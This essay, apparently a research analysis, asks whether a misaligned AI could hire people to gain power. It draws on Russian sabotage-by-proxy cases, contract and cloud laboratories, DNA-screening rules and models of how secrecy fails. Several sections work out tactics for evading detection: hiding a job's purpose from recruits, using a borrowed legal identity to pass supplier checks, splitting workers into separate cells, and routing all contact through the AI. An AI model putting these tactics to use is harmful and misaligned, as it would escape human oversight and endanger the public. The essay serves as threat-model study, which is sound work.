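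Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, a 22-year-old from Croydon who worked at Gatwick Airport. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college, who invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. So only the first one or two recruits were found online, and the rest were recruited through personal connections. Only Earl knew that the job was for Wagner or why Wagner had picked that warehouse. Reeves said he had heard that the target was a "bad person".

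Rose lit the fire while Mensah streamed it live to Earl. A lorry driver parked beside the building tried to put it out, and 60 firefighters came. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats five metres away. The companies lost nearly £200,000, and the judge put the total, including repairs and the costs of the insurance claim, at about £1.3 million. The Crown Prosecution Service put it at around £1 million.

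| Person | Promised | Received | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Not stated | €5,000 in cryptocurrency | 17 years |
| Reeves | £8,000 | Apparently nothing | 12 years |
| Mensah | £20,000 | No evidence of payment | 9 years |
| Rose | Not stated | Not stated | 8 years, plus a 10-month sentence for carrying a knife |
| Asmena | Not stated | Not stated | 7 years |

The sums come from what the men told probation officers and a psychiatrist, so they may be inaccurate. Earl's and Reeves's prison terms also cover other offences. Earl's contacts complained that the attack was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. If they paid only the €5,000, Wagner caused damage worth roughly 300 times what it spent on the recruits. This estimate excludes the handlers' wages and any money Wagner lost on failed jobs.

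Within three weeks Earl was organising a bigger attack, on a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair belonging to Yevgeny Chichvarkin, a prominent critic of Vladimir Putin. He also planned to have Chichvarkin kidnapped. Earl agreed a price of £25,000 with Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in South Wales, but would pay at most a quarter of that unless the building burned down completely. This time Privet Bot insisted on approving the time and place of the fire.

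Local officers at first treated the Leyton fire as an ordinary one, according to Inside Croydon (2025). Associated Press (2025) reports that a trainee detective flagged the case after realising that Ukrainians owned the business and that the warehouse contained communications devices used by the military. Detectives arrested Earl on 10 April and the other four arsonists between then and 1 August. The driver had used a car registered in his own name, though a jury acquitted him of knowing involvement. Rose had dropped a knife with his DNA on it. Police also recovered the video of the fire, which the buyer had demanded as proof, and it became evidence against the people who supplied it.

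Nobody in Russia was ever at risk of arrest. As the judge put it, "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

She also ruled that the arson had a terrorist connection for all five men, although four of them had not known its purpose. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case for a client without asking what is in it. If the case holds medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is more serious, whatever the burglar knew. The four men's ignorance reduced the extra punishment but did not remove it. The ruling goes further than Krook's point that real ignorance can protect a worker. These recruits knew they were committing a crime, and in England that is enough for a court to count the buyer's hidden motive against them.

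### A recruit who did not know the target

Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian builder in London, knew even less than the Leyton recruits. He was sometimes too short of money to eat properly and wanted to pay for his father's medical treatment. The Moscow Times' *You Attacked the Home of a Very High Ranking Individual* describes how a Russian-speaking Telegram user called "El Money" began giving him small jobs in the autumn of 2024. He put up posters and sprayed graffiti, then sprayed paint on vehicles, including one car for £500. By May 2025, El Money was offering him £2,000 to set a car on fire.

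Over five days that month, Lavrynovych burned the car and set fires at the front doors of two houses. All three had links to Keir Starmer, who was then prime minister. Members of Starmer's family were asleep in one of the houses, but nobody was hurt. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the judge found that Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared whose car it was. Only after the last fire did El Money tell him that he had attacked the home of somebody very important and should leave London. Police arrested him within hours, and he received seven years in prison. His friend Stanislav Carpiuc, who helped find an accomplice and tried to collect the money, stood to earn £100 at most and received two years.

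The first fire shows how hiding a job's purpose can ruin it. Carpiuc had recruited Petro Pochynok without telling him what he would be helping with. When Pochynok saw the car burning, he filmed it for two seconds and ran away. El Money was dissatisfied and sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, but by then the car had gone, and he received nothing.

El Money's methods otherwise handled the difficulties of hiring strangers fairly well. Recruits started with posters, which tested their reliability at a stage when little was lost if they vanished. The work was also easier to check than most errands. El Money watched the news, complained when no article appeared, and promised the cryptocurrency once one did. A news report is much harder for a recruit to fake than a photograph, so a buyer can confirm an arson remotely in a way that isn't possible for a parcel left behind a wall.

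The trial did not establish who El Money was, and the court could convict both men without doing so. A BBC investigation (2026) traced the fires to the Russian state, and Semafor's *Russia likely culprit in UK arson attacks* (2026) reports that the investigation found evidence that a young Russian diplomat had recruited the two men. The Russian embassy rejected "any attempt to associate Russia or its foreign ministry with unlawful activities", according to GB News' *Arson attacks on Keir Starmer’s London home carried out by Russia-backed puppets*. The Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy to commit arson* describes detectives' evidence against the recruits, including shop footage and a petrol can with Lavrynovych's DNA, but nothing comparable on the buyer.

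### How many attacks there have been

Several organisations keep lists of such incidents, and their totals differ because they define incidents differently. Associated Press counts only incidents that Western officials have linked to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus, but it also includes cyberattacks and propaganda. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC compiled *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), which concentrates on physical attacks and plots and the people behind them. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London includes suspected as well as confirmed sabotage, according to StratNews Global's *Russia’s Expanding Sabotage Threatens Europe*. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports the latest IISS finding.

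| Compiler | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 145 incidents | February 2022 to December 2025 |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | 151 incidents | February 2022 to February 2026 |
| IISS | 16 per cent more sabotage than a year earlier | 12 months to September 2026 |
| German security authorities | 320 suspected attempts | 2025 |

Germany alone recorded more than twice as many suspected cases in one year as ICCT found in all of Europe in four years. ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) points out that the German figure includes repeated sightings of unidentified drones. Investigators rarely find out who was responsible. Some of the cases probably had nothing to do with Russia, while others may be successful operations that nobody has been able to prove.

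The trend is also hard to measure. The Associated Press counted one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in 2025 by December. Intelligence officials told the AP that Russia had probably paused the campaign to please the new Trump administration and had since resumed it. But counts for recent years start out too low, because linking a fire to a foreign state takes months. ICCT's February 2026 update added 20 incidents from 2024 that its researchers had missed.

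Many cases become public only after an investigation ends, so the lists contain a disproportionate share of failures and arrests. This makes it impossible to calculate how often these jobs succeed or how often police solve them. The lists do include some serious plots that police stopped, such as one in October 2025 to send incendiary parcels through a Ukrainian courier company.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told Associated Press that Russia had no connection with the campaign, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected similar accusations in September 2026. Some independent researchers are also cautious about attributing incidents to Russia. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) describes Russian involvement in its incidents as strongly suspected. The evidence is much stronger for a case like Leyton, where a court examined the messages, than for a drone sighting near an airport.

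### Who takes the jobs

ICCT identified 172 people involved in the 151 incidents it studied. About 95 per cent had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and about half had travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. Only 11 were under 18, so this market depends much less on children than Foxtrot does. The largest group were immigrants from former Soviet states, mostly Ukrainians in their thirties to fifties who were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs.

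Nearly all of these saboteurs worked for money, often very little. Most of those who travelled received a few hundred euros. *Russia's Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that some recruits earned as little as $10. The highest payments, often several thousand euros, went to 26 people whom ICCT calls "believers" because they openly supported the Kremlin.

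ICCT puts Earl's group among the believers, but the judge, who had read Earl's messages, thought his enthusiasm for Russia might have been role play and his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". If Earl was a believer, Wagner offered him a cause, which an AI could not, but if he was greedy, anyone with €5,000 and an exciting story might have hired him.

A buyer can also attract recruits by inventing a political cause for the job. After one recruit failed to burn down a house, handlers advertised a bounty for the arson in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Other Russian-backed channels posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques.

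Roughly 90 per cent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. Friends often did the recruiting, as in Leyton. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from prewar acquaintances who now worked for Russian military intelligence. An AI could find its first recruit through an advertisement and let that person bring in others.

### Whether cheap sabotage works

Those who think the campaign is effective point to the time and manpower Europe spends responding to it. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that investigating Russian interference now takes up as much of the agency's time as terrorism. After explosives damaged a Polish railway line in November 2025, Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure, although the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. On this view, even a foiled plot is a success, because police in several countries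 have to trace everyone involved. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) likewise argues that small incidents add up to a coordinated attempt to make supporting Ukraine more expensive.

The main objection is that Europe still supports Ukraine. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (Edwards and Seidenstein, 2025), an IISS study, concluded that Russia had so far failed to achieve its primary aim, though it also found that European governments were struggling to respond. More than a year later, a new IISS study found that arson and the use of explosives had increased but aid had not stopped, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). The attacks have also brought some of Russia's opponents closer together. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia now run joint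 investigations into attacks organised by foreign intelligence services.

Russia turned to amateurs after losing so many trained officers, but this isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, because a service can find advantages in a method it adopted out of necessity. More worryingly, the return of sabotage suggests to Kevin Riehle, who has studied Soviet plans for it, that Russian services are again working to Soviet-era thresholds. The KGB, the Soviet security service, prepared such attacks for a period of rising tension before a war. If he is right, today's small fires are a poor guide to what Russia might order later.

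The evidence best supports the conclusion that Russia has spread fear, gained publicity and taken up a great deal of police time for little money, but has not changed policy. ICCT's 151 incidents amount to about three a month across the continent, and most of the known attacks did little damage. The officials who stress the burden on their services are well placed to measure it, but they also have an interest in protecting their budgets. A buyer who wanted to distract the authorities could learn from this campaign, but one who needed to stop a government from doing something would have little reason to expect a few dozen fires a year to be enough.

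### What a private buyer would lack

Much of the handlers' work did not require state backing. They wrote messages, chose targets, sent cryptocurrency and watched videos, all of which a capable AI could do. Russia's intelligence services may know more about possible targets than an outsider could, but the warehouse in Leyton belonged to a business that had been openly shipping goods to Ukraine since 2022.

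The safe territory a state provides is harder to replace, and it also protects North Korea's remote workers. The suspects in the Polish railway attack left for Belarus immediately afterwards. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes a Cuban-born dance instructor living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. A state can also offer things that money does not buy. ICCT found several cases in which people convicted or wanted for crimes in Russia disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs.

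Russia can also tolerate being blamed. The fires near Starmer's family were partly a message, which would have been of little use if nobody could guess who sent it. A misaligned AI would usually have reason to hide its involvement. It might benefit for a while from investigators' habit of suspecting Russia, but if they found its servers, it might not get a second attempt.

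## Contract laboratories and manufacturers

A misaligned AI could get skilled physical work done legally. Contract research organisations run experiments for drug companies and universities, and made-to-order manufacturers produce parts from a customer's drawings. Cloud laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet to robots, which carry out the experiments and return the data. These suppliers advertise openly and want repeat business, so they have much less reason to cheat a buyer than an anonymous criminal does. They also sell help in developing new technology, which criminal markets hardly offer.

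### How an order works

A customer usually starts by asking for a quotation. A website may price a standard part or routine test immediately. For unusual work, the supplier's specialists first need to discuss what the customer wants and whether their methods can achieve it. The two sides then sign a contract that covers the price, the deadline and who owns the results. The supplier checks the customer, does the work and delivers goods or data.

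| Step | What the buyer needs besides money |
|---|---|
| Quotation | A precise specification and, for unusual work, a conversation with experts |
| Contract | A person or company that can sign and that the supplier could sue |
| Customer checks | Proof of identity and, for controlled materials, a licence or evidence of a legitimate purpose |
| Production | Someone to answer technical questions when a step fails |
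| Delivery | An address and someone to receive the goods, unless the product is data |

An AI could probably handle the technical conversations itself, but it would need a legal identity from somebody else, perhaps through a company like the ones the Wangs set up for North Korean workers. A cloud laboratory suits a buyer without a body because the results arrive as a file. A machine, however, needs a building to house it and someone to install and repair it.

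### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The best-documented case of an AI using such a laboratory is a joint project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells rather than in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, and the robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

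In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates of 384 wells each, including 480 plates in the six main rounds. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that another team had recently reported, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the laboratory work still needed experienced operators. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures that the robots followed and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and tested the most promising recipes by hand in larger tubes. Ginkgo hired another company to make the DNA in bulk. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 worked at Ginkgo.

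GPT-5's share of the saving is hard to determine. More than 90 per cent of the earlier recipe's cost came from two ingredients, the cell extract and the DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure used a fixed, smaller amount of each. The published figures imply that these smaller amounts explain over four-fifths of the fall in cost per litre. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with these smaller amounts, and the higher yield contributed almost as much to the final saving as the cheaper mixture did. But Ginkgo improved both the extract and the DNA partway through, just before GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper. Results improved sharply after these changes, and nobody can separate their effects. Smith and colleagues also did not compare GPT-5 with scientists or a simpler program using the same robots.

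The recipe may not work as well for other products. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 more proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough for a standard laboratory method to detect.

Ingredients were probably a small part of the project's cost. The wells on 580 plates hold about 4.5 litres in total, which would cost around $7,500 at the earlier recipe's price per litre. Waste and expensive early mixtures may have made the real figure several times higher, but the salaries of dozens of specialists would have cost far more. Smith and colleagues write that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories. That may be true once a procedure is running, but an outside customer with an unusual request would also have to pay to set it up.

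The project did not test whether an AI could become a customer. OpenAI and Ginkgo were partners, so GPT-5 never had to request a quote, sign a contract or prove its identity.

### Who must screen orders for DNA

Customer checks have received the most attention in gene synthesis, where companies make DNA to a sequence the customer sends. The industry checks orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and also checks who its customers are. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, confirm that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it.

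According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a US policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must check their customers, use screening tools verified by a government standards agency, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers covered by the policy must also get benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, from certified suppliers. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

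According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the old system relied mainly on suppliers' statements that they complied. The new one has stronger penalties, including up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But it will not be fully in force until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market, but neither has become law.

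The UK has guidance on screening but no law requiring it. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some regulated organisms, suppliers should also ask for proof that the customer is legally allowed to have the material. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law on screening, as The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported.

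The European Union has no common screening requirement yet. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed one for all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. In a 2026 opinion, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommended going further by licensing the customers who may receive products of concern, much as governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

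Much screening is therefore still voluntary. Members of the International Gene SynthesisConsortium, an industry group, have promised to screen, and an international technical standard explains how. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt that standard. Screening also needs to become more reliable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose that by 2030, 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

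A law covering the whole US market could have a large effect abroad, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. It could also favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

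These rules cover only a small part of what an AI might want from a laboratory. A supplier that checks every customer's identity would still ask for a name when an AI ordered harmless DNA, but it would have no special reason to ask about the research. Questions about legitimate use are harder to answer than a request for a name, because a borrowed name does not provide a research history or a plausible reason for the order.

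### Technique without knowledge

A contract laboratory mostly sells methods its staff already know. The customer has to decide which question to ask, choose an experiment that could answer it and work out what to try after a failure. A customer who cannot do this might pay for thousands of accurate measurements and learn nothing useful.

More money would not make up for this, because there are too many possible experiments. A mixture of 20 ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, can be made in 5^20 ways, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at the pace of the Ginkgo project would take more than a billion years. Even a buyer with a hundred laboratories would still need to know which combinations were worth trying.

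Even a buyer who knows what to ask for can only buy what is on sale. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have lowered the cost further, but most were not on sale, so Ginkgo left them out. A company could have developed a way to make them, but only as a separate research project. Advanced technology often depends on many parts that nobody yet sells. When a supplier sells a finished part, the buyer's opponents can usually order it too.

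Purchased laboratory work adds to a buyer's scientific ability but does not replace it. A buyer who understands a problem can use a contract laboratory to test ideas faster, but a buyer who doesn't will have trouble writing a useful order.

### An AI that lacks only the bench

This limit may matter much less to an AI than to a criminal gang, because the AI could already have the scientific knowledge. It would then need only the equipment and workers that contract laboratories provide. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) raises a related concern, warning that advances in DNA synthesis and robotic laboratories are widening access to the skills needed for misuse.

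The Ginkgo project gives this argument some support. Before GPT-5 received the other team's paper, it had already suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made that team's recipe successful. Only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran had fundamental flaws, one because GPT-5 had converted a unit wrongly and filled every well with nothing but two sugars. The software check had already rejected other designs, and the team allowed for this by generating twice as many as it needed. Even so, the technology has improved a lot since 2023. *GPT-Lab*, a paper from that year on connecting a GPT model to a chemistry robot, reported that the model often gave inaccurate answers and knew little beyond the papers it had been given.

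But the task suited an AI unusually well. The method already existed, a single number measured success, and the robots could test thousands of mixtures at once. Research on a new technology rarely has such a clear target, and researchers may first have to invent a way to measure progress.

Ginkgo's laboratory staff also supplied some of the necessary knowledge. In the first round, GPT-5 detected that repeated tests of the same mixture could differ by more than 40 per cent. The staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several of them, because some ingredients were coming out of solution and others were hard for the robots to dispense accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17 per cent. An AI does not need all of this practical skill if the supplier's staff have it. For a method that nobody has used before, though, the staff would also be learning, and would need to know more about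 the customer's aim.

If an AI hid its purpose by showing specialists only part of the project, they would be less able to correct its mistakes, as would unwitting workers sent on an errand.

Experiments also take time. Most of Ginkgo's reactions ran for 20 hours, and the last three rounds took two months even with robots. An AI could run more experiments in parallel if it could pay for them, but it would still have to wait whenever one experiment depended on the result of another.

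## Can hired people make up for a lack of superior technology?

An AI that bought a few experiments, a bank account and some errands would still be a long way from overpowering anyone. Karnofsky's argument needs such purchases to add up to something that could withstand a government. It depends on four premises:

1. An AI can earn or steal money.
2. Money buys hands and skills.
3. Enough hands and skills give the AI what superior technology would have given it.
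4. Nobody notices the purchases, or nobody stops them, for long enough.

The four premises are not independent. Each extra worker makes the AI stronger but also adds a person who could expose it, so a plan that needs more workers is harder to hide. If the premises were independent and each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent.

### Earning money and renting computers

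METR, a research group that began as the Alignment Research Center's testing team, studies whether an AI could support itself. Kinniment and colleagues called the ability they were looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI with this ability could make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power for more copies of itself. It would not have to steal its own weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, because somebody else might leak them. The copies could then pay to run faster and possibly train more advanced successors.

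According to METR, as cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this would require completing tasks that take a person weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that took people about 2 hours 17 minutes. The length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to a METR figure cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). At that rate, it would have reached about 37 hours, nearly a full working week, by December 2026, and would reach between three and four working weeks eight months later.

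Earning money is probably the easiest step for an AI that hires people, even though the shop and café that AI agents ran both lost money. North Korean workers already pass much of their programming to AI models and collect the wages. Spending money on hired help gets much less consistent results. Strangers have sold large numbers of bank accounts and committed arson for a few thousand euros, but Besa Mafia never carried out a murder for its customers.

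### Strength that opponents can buy too

In Bostrom's account, superior technology would give an AI weapons that it could build quickly and cheaply and that would still overpower armies. Hired people seldom provide an advantage like that, because governments can hire people too and have more money. An AI also can't copy workers the way it can cheaply copy itself, so it would have to pay each one. Paying $30,000 a year to each of two million people, roughly as many as serve in the US armed forces and reserves, would cost $60 billion a year in wages alone.

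In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, hired people mainly help to set up the headquarters, where the AIs then develop weapons and build factories. Karnofsky does not expect them to do the fighting. On this account, they would protect the AIs until the AIs had superior technology, but would not be a substitute for it. Unwitting manufacturers might also produce robots with a hidden way for the AIs to take control. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, and might also be unsure how serious the threat was.

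In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky repeated that the AIs' main strength would be their numbers. A reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that they might think far faster than people, and that copies of one AI could work together more coherently than any corporation. These advantages would help an employer. A human organiser with 1,000 workers has to rely on middle managers, whereas an AI could assign a separate copy to manage each worker, and that copy would never sleep or forget to reply.

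Critics of Karnofsky's scenario doubt that large numbers of AI copies would help so much. A new product needs prototypes, parts, trials and often official approval, and more copies of an AI cannot make a factory deliver sooner. Large numbers of knowledge workers are also hard to organise, even if each one is competent. Rival companies and countries might also have similar AIs within six months to two years.

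Those rivals could use their AIs for defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers a scenario in which misaligned AI wipes out most of humanity in 2030. He objects that a world with medicine and manufacturing advanced enough for such an attack should also have much better protection against it. Technology is superior only relative to an opponent's, so an AI that depended on hired help while everyone else's technology improved could fall further behind.

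Karnofsky argued that a balance of power would not help if AIs everywhere cooperated against people. By 2025 he thought AIs at different companies might have trouble coordinating, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He also observed that the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won. If most AIs stayed on their owners' side, a misaligned AI that hired people would still face opponents with more money, more workers and more AI copies.

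### How quickly secrecy runs out

Suppose each hire independently has the same chance, p, of exposing the whole plan. The plan survives one hire with probability 1 − p and n hires with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per hire | 10 hires | 100 hires | 500 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 per cent | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5 per cent | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

If each hire carries a 1 per cent risk of exposing the plan, the plan will more likely than not have failed after 69 hires. If only one recruit in four does the job, 100 finished jobs take about 400 recruits, and the chance of staying hidden falls from 37 per cent with fully reliable recruits to about 2 per cent. Patience helps an AI find someone who does the job, but each failed attempt leaves another person who could talk.

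The risk per hire, p, is the chance that the job produces a complaint or a suspicious record, multiplied by the chance that somebody takes it seriously and the chance that the investigation reaches the rest of the plan. If each chance were one in five, p would be 0.8 per cent. Because p changes in proportion to each of them, a police force that followed up twice as many odd reports would double the risk even if no more workers came forward.

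Nobody knows p, and this uncertainty makes the plan more likely to survive than the average value of p would suggest. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent, an average of about 1 per cent. Over 500 hires, the plan would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving at the lower figure and almost no chance at the higher one. Its overall chance is therefore about 30 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent if p were known to be 1 per cent.

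### Evidence from exposed conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate such a risk is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). David Robert Grimes wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, and estimated the risk per person per year instead of per hire. He took three real scandals, assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and worked backwards to the chance that any one person involved would give it away in a year.

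| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, compared with about 42 people at the highest. A group of 500 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year at the lowest rate and an 89 per cent chance at the highest. These chances are far higher than 0.7 per cent, but the rates come from government staff who had careers to protect and often believed in their work. A stranger paid $100 for an errand would have little reason to be as discreet.

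Grimes's formula is also inaccurate for very large groups. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. As a result, the formula gives even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The error is negligible for a few hundred people.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises more serious objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so three exposed cases may be a badly biased sample. Grimes's headcounts are also doubtful. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people can have known about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the chance per person would be about 100 times higher.

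The same mistake has the opposite effect when Grimes applies the rates to a suspected conspiracy. For the moon landing, he counted all 411,000 people who worked on the space programme at its peak and concluded that the secret would have come out within four years. Hagen suggests that a hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 400 people and Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of exposure would be 8 per cent over 50 years. The model can therefore support almost any conclusion about an AI's workers, depending on which of them are counted.

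Hagen also objects to counting Tuskegee from 1947, when penicillin could have cured the men, because doctors had been deceiving them since 1932. He is right about the history, but counting all 40 years only lowers the chance per person from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

Two of the criticisms matter more for hired labour. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that the three whistle-blowers were colleagues who found out about the wrongdoing but had not taken part in it. An AI's plan would likewise be at risk from people it never hired, such as bank staff, landlords and the neighbours of a laptop farm, and a count of workers alone leaves them out.

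The other criticism is that leaks often achieve nothing. Before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a telephone technician and two agency employees had described similar spying, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents. Peter Buxtun also tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone acted. A gig worker who told the police about a strange employer would have much less proof than Snowden and no obvious victim to point to.

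### Plots with more people

Research on terrorism has a larger sample and includes successes as well as failures. START (2016), a research centre at the University of Maryland, examined 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015 and found that plots with more people were more likely to succeed, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. The National Institute of Justice's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* offers the explanation that each preparatory act, such as buying materials, made failure more likely, but sharing the acts among several people made them less noticeable.

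This evidence counts against the idea that large plans will expose themselves. It suggests that the number of suspicious acts may be a better measure of risk than the number of people. But it does not prove that adding a person helps, because capable organisers may attract more followers. By contrast, Gordon Woo, who modelled terrorism for the insurance industry, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that major attacks were scarce because the authorities were able to stop larger groups.

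How the police infiltrate a group may matter more than the group's size. START (2017) found that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of jihadist plots in the United States, usually through surveillance or informants who joined early. An AI that recruited strangers through advertisements would make infiltration easy, since an officer could apply. Screening applicants would help only if the AI could tell an officer from a criminal through messages alone.

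These plots were also short. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, put the average at 270 days and estimated that 95 per cent lasted between 33 and 750 days. An AI headquarters that needed five years would have to go undetected for longer than nearly all of these plots lasted. The comparison overstates the AI's risk of detection, because renting a building and filling it with computers is legal and does not look like preparation for an attack.

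### Unwitting workers and separate cells

The calculation treats all hires alike and assumes that a single exposure ends the whole operation. An organiser could make both assumptions less accurate by hiding the purpose of the work and keeping groups of workers apart.

Suppose 450 of 500 workers know nothing about the plan and each have a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, while the other 50 know enough to each have a 1 per cent chance. The plan's chance of survival is then 39 per cent, up from 0.7 per cent if all 500 had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The 50 informed workers account for about half of the remaining risk.

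Workers' ignorance may not lower the risk so much. Unwitting workers can reveal less, but they also have less to fear from the police. Christina Chapman knew her work was illegal and carried on for three years, whereas news of her case led other people to call the FBI about their own laptop jobs. Publicity like that could lead hundreds of unwitting workers to come forward in the same week, so the risks they pose would no longer be independent.

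Separate cells limit what a single report reveals, but they protect a plan only if it can lose some of them. If the 500 workers are split into 50 cells of ten, and the risk is again 1 per cent per worker, each cell has about a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The AI would lose about five cells on average. If it needs any 40 of the 50, it has about a 99 per cent chance of keeping enough. If it needs all 50, the chance is still 0.7 per cent.

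The result also depends on whether investigators who find one cell can trace the others. The next table shows how the plan's chance of survival changes with the chance that a discovered cell leads to whoever directs them all.

| Chance that a discovered cell leads to the organiser | Chance that the organiser stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 79% |
| 20 per cent | 38% |
| 50 per cent | 9% |
| 100 per cent | 0.7% |

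Human networks have to balance secrecy against speed. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a study of criminal networks, describes this trade-off in terms of density, the number of links between members divided by the number of possible links. In a dense network, one arrest can reveal many other people. A sparse network hides its members better, but messages travel more slowly because they pass through more people.

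An AI with enough copies could escape much of this trade-off by dealing with each worker directly. If 100 workers each know only the AI, the network has 100 links out of a possible 5,050, a density of 2 per cent, but a message between any two workers has to pass through only the AI. By the study's measure of how easily information travels, this network is about half as efficient as one where everybody knows everybody.

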